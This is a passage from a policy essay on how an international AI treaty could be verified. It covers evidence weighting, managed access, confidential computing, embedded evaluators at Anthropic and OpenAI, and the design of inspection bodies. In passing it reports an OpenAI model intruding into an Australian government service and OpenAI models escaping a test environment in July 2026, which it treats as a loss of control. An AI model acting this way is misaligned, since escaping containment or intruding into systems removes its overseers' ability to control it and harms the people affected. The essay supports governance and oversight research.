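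The calculation works only if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose that 1 percent of innocent clusters have some feature that sets off every test, such as a mistake in the chip register that all the tests use. Each test still has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, so checking the tests one at a time would not reveal the problem. In the worst case, the tests always give the same result and amount to a single test.

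| Positive results | Tests err independently | 1 percent of innocent clusters trigger every test | Tests always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Two | 87% | 59% | 27% |
| Three | 99% | 60% | 27% |

When the tests share a flaw, the third adds almost nothing. Investigators would learn more by looking for the flaw than by running a fourth test that shares it. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", and a whistleblower and a power sensor probably are prone to different errors. But three allied intelligence agencies may all make the same error if they relied on the same informant.

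Governments will also disagree about the starting probability. A rival that puts it at 20 percent will be 82 percent sure after one positive result, while an ally that puts it at 0.5 percent will be 8 percent sure. After three independent positives, the rival will be 99.9 percent sure and the ally 97 percent. Investigators should therefore report how strongly the evidence favours a breach, as forensic scientists often do with DNA, and let governments apply their own starting probabilities.

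These figures are only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate them. A false alarm rate measured in a laboratory may not hold in a real data centre, and a detection rate measured on cooperative companies may be of little use against a state that is trying to cheat. The arithmetic is most useful for finding evidence that investigators have counted twice.

### What to do with an ambiguous result

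A 27 percent chance of a breach is too high to ignore and too low for an accusation. Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, most of them harsher than the one before:

1. Inspectors ask for clarification. A permanent commission of experts from the treaty's members could resolve many misunderstandings this way.
2. They focus on the suspicious site, company or employees, with more random samples and more analysts. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts a nuclear facility's whole stock. This is slow and expensive, which gives companies a reason to keep good records.
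3. They use more intrusive checks. An automated test that normally reveals only "yes" or "no" could, with the state's cooperation, reveal a few kilobytes, at the risk of exposing an algorithm or some training data. More people could also examine the company's declarations, starting with its own staff and ending, if necessary, with inspectors reading its code.
4. They demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
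5. The governments enforcing the treaty impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

A pause should need less proof than a penalty because it is temporary and can prevent harm. Courts use the same logic. The International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya in January 2020, almost seven years before it decided whether Myanmar had committed genocide. But a pause would not stop a hidden cluster, and at $2 per chip-hour, switching off the cluster in the sample case would cost about $13 million a week. Inspectors should therefore have to show that the run could exceed the limit before the inspection ends, and the treaty should set a date when the pause ends unless they find more evidence.

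Partial penalties are harder to defend. Baker and colleagues propose them to deter a state from dividing one serious violation into many ambiguous ones. But if each finding has a 40 percent chance of being a real breach, six out of ten penalties will punish innocent conduct. It would be better to judge the findings together. If ten such findings are independent, the chance that all ten are innocent is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. The joint body could then report a pattern of violations without proving any single one. It would first have to rule out a common cause, such as an unusual cooling system that causes false sensor readings at all ten sites.

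### When refusal counts against a state

Baker and colleagues mention two ways to treat a state that refuses to cooperate. Inspectors could presume that it is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make the refusal itself a breach.

Presuming guilt when a state refuses a request for evidence is risky because innocent states also have secrets. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce naval orders, citing secrecy, and the International Court of Justice declined to infer anything from the refusal. Suppose inspectors put the chance of a breach at 27 percent, and 80 percent of guilty states would refuse a particular request. If 60 percent of innocent states would also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of a breach only to 33 percent. If just 20 percent of innocent states would refuse, it raises the chance to about 60 percent.

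Inspectors can make a refusal more informative by making the request easier for an innocent state to accept. They should ask for a specific record, offer managed access to protect unrelated secrets, and allow enough time. If the state still refuses without a good reason, inspectors can draw an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt its case. The inference should extend only to what that evidence could have shown. For example, if a state withholds a data centre's electricity bills, inspectors could infer heavy use of the centre, but not who ordered a training run, because the bills would not show that.

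Treating refusal as a separate breach, as the IAEA's board did with Iran, avoids most of this guesswork. But the penalty needs to be severe, or a guilty state will refuse and accept the punishment.

### The evidence in the sample case

Suppose an engineer in State A reports the undeclared run to the joint body. The investigators start with a 2 percent chance that the run took place. They judge that such a detailed account is 30 times as likely if it did as if it did not, which raises the chance to 38 percent. Electricity and billing records then confirm that the cluster was busy for 90 days. Many innocent clusters are equally busy, so this only doubles the odds, raising the chance to 55 percent.

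Inspectors next find a half-trained model on a disk in State B, and its weights match those of the company's new model. If this find is 20 times as likely when the run was real as when it wasn't, the chance that the run was real rises to 96 percent. All these multipliers are invented, and the last one assumes that the disk is independent evidence. If the engineer supplied it, one dishonest person could have produced both the story and the disk, and the investigators couldn't multiply the two figures.

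The investigators also have to prove that the run passed 10²⁶ operations. A run on 40,000 chips for 90 days would pass that limit if the chips averaged more than about 32 percent of their peak speed. Suppose the company's records, checked against the model, give an estimate of 40 percent, with a standard error of four percentage points. The chance that the run passed the limit is then about 97.5 percent, and the chance that it both took place and passed the limit is 0.96 × 0.975, or about 94 percent. With a standard error of eight points, the combined figure falls to about 80 percent. Each additional fact that the investigators have to prove lowers their overall confidence, although more evidence for any one fact can raise it.

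At 94 percent, the evidence against State B, which had a duty to declare any such run on its territory, would probably be clear and convincing. The case against State A also requires proof that the company was the customer. If bank transfers and login records make that 95 percent likely given everything else, the combined probability is about 89 percent. That might justify a formal finding and an order to open the company's records, but governments might reasonably want stronger evidence before imposing heavy sanctions.

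None of this evidence supports a charge that State A's government ordered the run. A company that deceived its government would have left the same disk, bills and logins, so government involvement is not the only reasonable inference.

If State C can obtain the reseller's customer records but refuses to hand them over, the joint body can find that state in breach of the duty to cooperate without estimating any probabilities about the run.

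## How can a state be inspected without giving up its secrets?

If State B opens its data centre, inspectors looking for one undeclared training run may also learn how the owner connects and cools 40,000 chips, which other customers use the building and where a missile would do the most damage. State B could therefore have good reasons to keep them out even if it has complied with the treaty.

### Why two states can want a deal and still not get one

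*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals rarely agree to limit arms because the monitoring they would need often reveals too much. Arms races are expensive, so limits could often leave both sides better off. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. Monitoring has to be likely enough to detect cheating without giving the monitoring side too large a military advantage, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

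In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other monitors it. If future benefits count as much as present ones, the first state complies when

chance that cheating comes to light × reward for complying ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from success − cost of trying.

Suppose an attempt to arm costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, which would bring a gain of 50. The right side is then 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The reward for complying is 10. A successful attempt always comes to light, but satellites detect only 20 percent of unsuccessful ones. The left side is therefore (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) × 10 = 2.8, which is less than 4, so the state cheats. If inspectors detect 80 percent of unsuccessful attempts, the left side rises to 8.2 and the state complies.

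But the inspectors also learn things that would help their government win a war. The inspected state has to leave that government a larger share of the benefits so that it doesn't abandon the deal and use its advantage. If this cuts the inspected state's reward from 10 to 4, the left side falls to 3.3 and the state cheats again. The deal fails with or without inspectors, although both sides would prefer it to an arms race.

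Coe and Vaynman find that after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful arms limits covered only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

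The test-ban talks of 1963 illustrate the trade-off. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not figures from technical experts.

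A hypothetical example shows why science couldn't settle how many inspections were enough. If 70 tremors a year were ambiguous, six of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 24 percent chance of finding at least one test and seven visits a 48 percent chance. An expert could call either number of visits inadequate. The governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty wording. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the only category that required intrusive checks. The Soviet Union continued testing underground until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

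Negotiators of an AI treaty could reach a similar compromise, limiting large data centres, which satellites can find, and leaving out research. They might not agree on even that much. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can work on making it enforceable. Daley adds that a country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival any warning.

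### Does better AI analysis make the problem worse?

Daley considers an agreement similar to the one in the sample case, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He argues that familiar verification problems make one another worse in AI. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect more violations, but it also lets them infer more about matters outside the treaty. If the inspected state responds by releasing less, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

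A state that gives inspectors raw data may reveal more than it intends. Inspectors can use power recordings to help identify training, but better software might also use them to estimate a model's size, or combine them with job advertisements and satellite images to work out what a company is planning. The state can't take the recordings back, so it has to consider the software that its rival will have in five years.

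Daley's argument is less convincing where the treaty controls what information leaves the building, because analysts cannot extract information they never receive. If the software runs inside a sealed device and inspectors receive only a yes or a no, better software improves detection without exposing more. It could even reduce exposure by raising fewer false alarms, which lead to intrusive visits. Among 1,000 innocent sites, cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would spare 40 an investigation. In Daley's own design, a joint secretariat receives only narrowly specified records, which would weaken the effect he describes.

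AI is still difficult to inspect. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that a technology is harder to inspect when outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and when both the armed forces and the economy depend on it deeply. AI chips meet both conditions, and one data center may serve a hospital, a bank and an intelligence agency.

### Ways to show less

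The oldest solution is managed access, which limits what inspectors see on a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors pick some rooms at random instead of opening all of them. It may also allow samples to be tested only for the presence of banned chemicals. Most of this would work for counting chips. If 5 percent of the cabinets in a data centre held undeclared chips, opening 60 at random would reveal at least one about 95 percent of the time. But logging off the computers would hide what inspectors for an AI treaty most need to check.

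The inspectors must trust that the covered areas contain nothing relevant, though random choice reduces how much trust they need. The state must trust the inspectors to be discreet, because they can't forget the building's layout or its guards' routines on request. A state can limit what inspectors learn by keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, as Harack and colleagues recommend.

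A second remedy is to use a device that inspects the evidence and reports only pass or fail. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on instruments that would measure plutonium from weapons behind a barrier and show inspectors a green or red light. A similar device for an AI treaty could read a training log and report only whether the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

Each side has reason to distrust such a device if the other builds it. The inspected state could rig the light to always show green, and the inspectors could hide a transmitter inside. The two sides can instead build a batch together. Each side then picks some at random to take apart, and they use the rest. This would expose a trick that affects many of the devices, but not a flaw in the design that neither side noticed.

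Even a device that works perfectly reveals some information with each yes-or-no answer. If inspectors could choose the limit in each question, they could halve the range of possible sizes each time, and 20 answers would identify one size among a million. The treaty should therefore fix the questions and how often inspectors may ask them.

Some questions are too complicated for a simple instrument, such as whether a model passes a set of safety tests. For these, inspectors could use *confidential computing*, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and hides it even from the machine's owner. A check would go like this:

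1. Both sides approve the program that will do the checking.
2. The processor loads the program and signs a statement that identifies it, called an attestation.
3. The inspected state verifies the statement and sends encrypted records that only that processor can unlock.
4. The program reports the agreed answer, and the processor erases the records.

Both sides have to trust the manufacturer's design and its protection of the signing keys, which is hard for China if the processor is American. The inspected state's engineers might extract the key and forge a passing result if the machine is in their building, while inspectors might extract the records if it is in theirs. Timing and power use can also leak information about the data, even if the encryption holds.

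A company that has read the tests can train its model to pass them, so Harack and colleagues recommend keeping the tests' content secret but running them on transparent infrastructure. The state then has to let a test it hasn't read run on its model, and rely on the surrounding software to block everything except the agreed answer. The secrecy also makes a biased or faulty test harder to notice, a problem that Harack and colleagues call "Who watches the watchers?".

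One proposal is to analyse the inspected state's records in a neutral data centre, so that neither side controls the computer alone. In one version, engineers would install single-purpose verification devices in the state's ordinary data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked would run the privacy-preserving analysis. Before it opened, each side's engineers could examine the building and the code and take apart randomly chosen chips. Both sides would then guard it. The inspected state would send it encrypted samples of its records, and only the result would leave.

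Under this arrangement, each state has to trust its own engineers, the joint guards and the host country, rather than the other side. This is better, but modern chips are so complex that examining a few cannot rule out every hidden circuit, and a building that held the secrets of several AI powers would be among the world's most attractive targets for spies. It should therefore hold only small samples, and only for short periods.

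### What outside evaluators may see at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two American companies began small private experiments with this kind of access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's reasoning resembles that of a state under inspection. Some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so outsiders examine it and share evidence and conclusions with the public. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions in their reports but can't veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

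A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can ask them to make redactions and to delay publication. The most detailed accounts of the terms are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the statements collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

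| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools and workspace, much as an employee has | Set areas of training, evaluation and internal use | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
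| What evaluators may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen the assessments, for which no standards exist yet.

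Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. That term would severely weaken a treaty investigation, because an inspector could follow up a whistleblower's account but couldn't report it unless the accused state formally confirmed it or the inspector found other proof. Apollo Research's right to disclose refusals and redactions is a much better term to copy. Readers then know where the evidence is thin, and each refusal has some consequence for the company.

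Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. International inspectors would need similar rules, because their home governments might want to know what they learned.

### Why a company's consent differs from a state's

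Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges also questions METR's independence, citing its admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of authority matters more for a treaty, since better recruitment can't fix it. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Choosing one's evaluators is normal for a company acting voluntarily, but it would defeat the purpose of an inspection.

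A state that consents by treaty can't lawfully refuse an agreed inspection, and it can pass laws that require unwilling companies to comply. A company's consent covers only its own offices and records. In the sample case, even if the company in State A showed evaluators everything it has, they would still have no right to enter the data centre in State B. A government could even forbid a willing company to show its models to foreigners.

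Anthropic and OpenAI mainly want to keep information from competitors and criminals, and redacting a public report largely achieves that. A state also fears the inspectors' own governments. It has to limit what the inspectors see, because redacting their report afterwards would be too late.

### When other people need to check the finding

Forensic evidence is supposed to let others check a conclusion, but these privacy tools are all designed to disclose as little as possible. A secret intelligence source creates a similar conflict, though inspectors can look for other evidence that isn't secret. Secrecy is harder to avoid with a pass-or-fail device or a neutral data centre, because it is part of how the test works.

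In METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion is most useful. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

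The redactions concerned a question that a treaty might depend on. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If that threshold were in a treaty, other governments would want to see the reasons for that judgment.

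Redaction doesn't always do this much damage. METR assessed four companies earlier in the year, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, nothing the companies redacted was important to the report's conclusions. The same right to redact can therefore be almost harmless for one question and seriously damaging for another, and negotiators can't easily predict which.

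On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the omitted information could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, recognising the case against publication but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

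Byrne's request suggests a workable compromise, which is to let more people check the evidence without making it public. A neutral data centre could keep the encrypted inputs to each check for a fixed period, with the keys divided so that neither side could decrypt them alone. If a state passed, the centre would delete the inputs at the end of the period. If it failed, a second team from other countries could repeat the analysis, and the state would have to disclose whatever they needed to understand the result. A compliant state would normally reveal very little, but one that failed by mistake would have to make the same disclosures, so a test's false alarm rate matters for secrecy as well as for fairness.

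Unlike in open science, third countries would still have to believe two teams instead of examining the evidence themselves. They could at least see whether teams with different loyalties reached the same answer, and they could read the checking program unless it contained secret tests.

### Keeping secrets in the sample case

Inspectors at State B's data centre could use managed access to find the disk with the half-trained model without reading other customers' data. They would then want to compare its weights with those of the company's new model, which may be the most valuable thing the company owns. State B could send an encrypted copy of the disk to the neutral data centre, and State A could require the company to send the new model's weights there. The program would report only whether the two models were related. If the company disputed a match, a second team could repeat the comparison.

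Working out whether the run passed 10²⁶ operations would expose more. The investigators would need the number of training tokens, which a competitor could use to learn how efficiently the company trains its models. They could run that calculation inside the centre too and report only "above" or "below". But a run of 1.24 × 10²⁶ operations is close enough to the limit for measurement error to matter, and "above" alone wouldn't show how close it was. The program should also report its margin of error, though this would reveal a little more about the run.

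## Who should investigate, and who should decide?

States must choose who will inspect State B's data centre and who will decide whether the findings amount to a breach. They could keep both jobs for themselves, or give them to an international agency, a network of national institutes or a group of private experts. They could also combine these designs in a joint body, as one detailed draft treaty on AI does.

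### Two rivals inspecting each other

Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites, and officials from both countries discussed disputes in a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Each government trusted its own inspectors, so neither needed convincing that a foreign official had been thorough. Each also revealed its secrets to one rival rather than to staff from dozens of countries. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI verification needs an international institution, but they consider one most valuable when three or more states must follow complicated procedures together, so two states might manage without one.

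Mutual inspection works poorly when relations between the two sides break down. When Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023, as Wasil and colleagues report, the commission could not order it to resume them because the commission decided by consensus. Third countries also learn very little from hearing two rivals accuse each other. In the sample case, a deal between only States A and B would not give them access to the reseller's records in State C.

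### An international agency

Third countries can more easily accept a report from an agency they belong to than an accusation from a rival. Wasil (2024) writes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies have given governments valuable information through rigorous inspections by scientists from around the world. An agency also lets small states share inspectors they could not afford alone.

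But powerful members can pressure an agency's staff. In April 2002 the OPCW's members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to remove its first director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. An international administrative tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful, but not until the next year. A treaty could make such a dismissal harder by giving the agency's head a single fixed term and listing the only grounds for removal.

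An agency also can't investigate in a country without a state's permission. The OPCW published a report on AI and chemical weapons in March 2026, but it can't make a private company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes But AI Companies Are Not Answering*. The usual answer is a treaty whose members consent in advance and must extend that consent to their companies. This works for members, but governments must first agree that the danger is serious. Wasil points out that the atomic bombs of the Second World War had convinced governments of the nuclear danger before they created the IAEA. Experts still disagree about whether and when AI would pose a comparable threat.

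### A network of national institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee the development of models above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and governance, and the network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada already had such institutes or similar bodies when the paper was published, so a network could start with existing staff. Each institute could also use its own country's laws to obtain records from companies.

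Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification, because outsiders check the institute that checks the companies. Civil aviation, shipping and finance have similar arrangements. States under inspection would probably prefer it because foreigners see less, but the states doing the checking would prefer to inspect directly because that gives them more reliable information.

A national institute might protect its country's leading company. Visits by experts from other members would help, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, already reviews its members this way. But Scholefield and colleagues did not list China among the countries with institutes, and a network without China could not verify a US-China agreement. In the sample case, each institute would also see only its own country's part of the run. A shared office would have to put the parts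 together, which would bring the network close to being an agency.

### Private experts without governments

The RAND study by Davis and colleagues proposes a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from security companies, universities and research organisations. Small teams, often of fewer than ten people, would investigate major cyber attacks, and the other members would look for faults in their conclusions. Governments could volunteer information but could not be members, for three reasons:

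- they often base accusations on evidence they won't publish;
- they make accusations for political purposes, and would try to shape the findings to suit their interests;
- they would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations.

Private experts could also start work without waiting for the major powers to agree on a treaty, which might take many years or never happen.

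Davis and colleagues expect the consortium to earn credibility by publishing its methods and evidence. They cite the private research group Bellingcat, whose work on flight MH17 supported the official findings and made them more precise. They also acknowledge that critics have accused the Russian security company Kaspersky of ignoring suspected Russian attacks, and that its American competitor FireEye received early money from the CIA's investment fund. A varied membership should reduce the influence of such loyalties, though it won't eliminate it. Some cases would also require government intelligence, and in those the consortium would have to declare that it could not reach a conclusion.

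A more basic problem for an AI treaty is that the consortium would get most of its evidence from victims who opened their own networks to it, and an undeclared training run has no such victim. The evidence belongs to the company, the data centre owner and the reseller, and private experts have no right to demand it from them. The design suits incidents such as the OpenAI model's intrusion into an Australian government service much better than hidden computing. Private experts could also test published models, as researchers did with DeepSeek's.

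### The draft that pairs an agency with two national efforts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, combines an agency with mutual inspection. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, receive declarations and coordinate inspections. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would sit above it. Both governments would also do their own verification through their intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to pass them everything it received, unfiltered. If the technical body missed a violation, or political pressure silenced it, each government would still have its own evidence.

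The two governments would keep tight control. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Together they would appoint its director-general for four years, renewable once, and could recall that person early. The director-general could change the compute limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

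Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but both council members would have to approve it. The host would then have 24 hours to open the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, describes its numbers as best guesses and suggests that states might settle such details outside the treaty, as they did with nuclear inspections.

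The voting rule matters far more than the numbers. The draft lets an accused council member vote, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one at home, and challenge inspections would work mainly against other countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would reply that neither power would join on other terms, and that neither needs the council's permission to use its own intelligence. This explains why the two might sign, but the council still couldn't reach a joint finding against either of them, and they are the countries most capable of a large violation. Barring the accused from voting would first require adding members to a council of two, because otherwise the accuser would decide alone.

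Another reason to add members is that a US-China deal depends on states that had no part in making it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under the draft, these other states could request inspections and the council could invite them to its debates, but they would have no vote. The draft offers members security and access to AI infrastructure, while states that stayed out would lose access to the chips. The council could grow later, but including a few elected seats from the start would be better, since a country is more likely to accept inspectors if it helps decide where they go.

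Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. The draft would copy the one used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Whether any such body could work now

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith. McGuire led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, and recalls that Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 talks while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. He thinks China uses such talks to seek technology, and that any agreement now would be "impossible to verify". He would tighten export controls until the American lead grew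 from eight months to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then want limits on American AI enough to accept limits of its own, and would comply for fear that superior American models would expose cheating.

His account of the 2024 talks is good evidence about Chinese motives at the time. But he gives no comparable evidence that verification is impossible, and the last step of his plan assumes Washington could detect violations. He also says little about why the United States would open its own data centres once it was two years ahead. The Cold War treaties included inspections because neither side assumed the other would act in good faith, so inspections don't require it.

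In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, calls an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely and verification practically impossible. His doubts are about the technology rather than China. He argues that advanced work may be secret, and that the technology has both civilian and military uses and spreads quickly to many users and systems. His argument is persuasive when applied to a comprehensive ban, which he was discussing, and to models that anyone can download, but much less so when applied to training runs that need tens of thousands of chips in one place.

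Another reason for doubt is that *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. The lack of precedent matters less for a duty to declare training runs, because a state that declares a run can still carry it out.

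*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that states can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If both are right, the joint body would only have to give each government enough evidence to keep complying, even if neither is trustworthy. But a shared interest in restraint is not enough if inspections reveal too many military secrets.

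### What should trigger a case

Many rules on AI incidents apply only when harm occurs. A treaty with the same trigger would never open the sample case, because an undeclared run may hurt nobody. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found this flaw in existing laws. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but a company that detects the theft can't see what the thief does with the weights.

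Gomez and colleagues would therefore send three kinds of event straight to an international response, even if no one has confirmed harm: a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. Similarly, the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. For other incidents, assessors would ask whether AI was a cause, whether several incidents share a root cause, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, and whether containing it requires other countries' help. They would then escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it.

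In a test on ten incidents, the method escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One of the five involved sexual or otherwise non-consensual deepfakes, which the chatbot Grok produced at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. No single image was severe enough to qualify, so the case qualified only when they were counted together. The method discarded a case of military targeting with AI because existing rules exclude it and the method applies their exclusions. An arms control treaty would have to drop that exclusion. The method would probably have immediately escalated the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment as a loss of control, before anyone had added up the damage.

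In the companion article *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado warn against relying on developers alone. Some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. The joint body would need to accept reports from such sources, and to treat a suspected treaty breach as enough to open a case even if nobody has been harmed.

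### Who may open it

Davis and colleagues would let only the victim of a cyber attack request an investigation. The consortium would then choose among the requests, much as the US Supreme Court hears about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each year. Four of the nine justices are enough to take a case, although a majority decides it. A similar rule would suit treaty breaches, because a majority couldn't block an investigation to protect a friendly state. Letting only victims make requests would not suit them.

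The number of members needed to block an inquiry shows how much voting rules differ:

| Rule | What it takes to proceed | Fewest members who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Proceeds unless three quarters of the 41-member council object | 31 |
| On-site inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force | 30 of 51 council members in favour | 22 |
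| A nine-member panel with the Supreme Court's rule | 4 of 9 in favour | 6 |
| Challenge inspection in the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | Both council members in favour | 1 |

The chemical weapons rule is the hardest to obstruct, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Yet no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and making inspections easy to approve is little use if no government will request one. The staff should therefore be able to open a case themselves. In the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, the technical body's own analysis can prompt the council to consider an inspection. A treaty could go further and let staff ask questions and demand specific records without a vote, requiring one only for site visits. An annual limit on visits would give states some protection against harassment.

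### Who investigates and who judges

Under the same draft, the requesting state and the inspected state must both approve the inspectors. An accused state could delay a visit by rejecting one name after another. The technical body would reduce this risk by keeping lists of inspectors approved in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter rule that would be worth copying. A state may reject names on the standing list, but not after it learns that a challenge inspection is coming.

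Investigators who have spent months building a case may find it hard to admit that it is weak. Davis and colleagues would have some members of the consortium investigate and others judge. The OPCW and the IAEA also separate the two roles, but their judges are governments, which can vote against a conclusion because they dislike it.

A better arrangement would put a panel of independent technical and legal experts between the investigators and the governments. Investigators would collect the evidence, the panel would publish a finding on which duty a state had broken, and governments would vote only on the response. Allies of the accused could then block a penalty but not the finding. The panel would need a permanent mandate, since Russia ended the UN's investigation in Syria by refusing to renew its mandate. Governments would give up some control, and the United States and China might refuse.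 They would be more likely to accept if a finding never triggered a penalty automatically.

Davis and colleagues would have the consortium seek a consensus among its experts and, if they couldn't agree, record majority and minority opinions. Members could also withdraw from a case or reserve comment. Everyone concerned would see the main findings before publication and have a fixed period to reply. The experts would state how confident they were in each finding.

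Publishing dissent makes a finding look weaker, but it lets other countries see what the experts disagree about. Doubts about whether a training run passed 10²⁶ operations raise a different problem from a belief that the treaty excuses a government that didn't know about the run. Dissenters should have to give reasons that others can check. If the only dissent comes from the accused state's own national and rests on no evidence, readers can take that into account.

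### What can follow a finding

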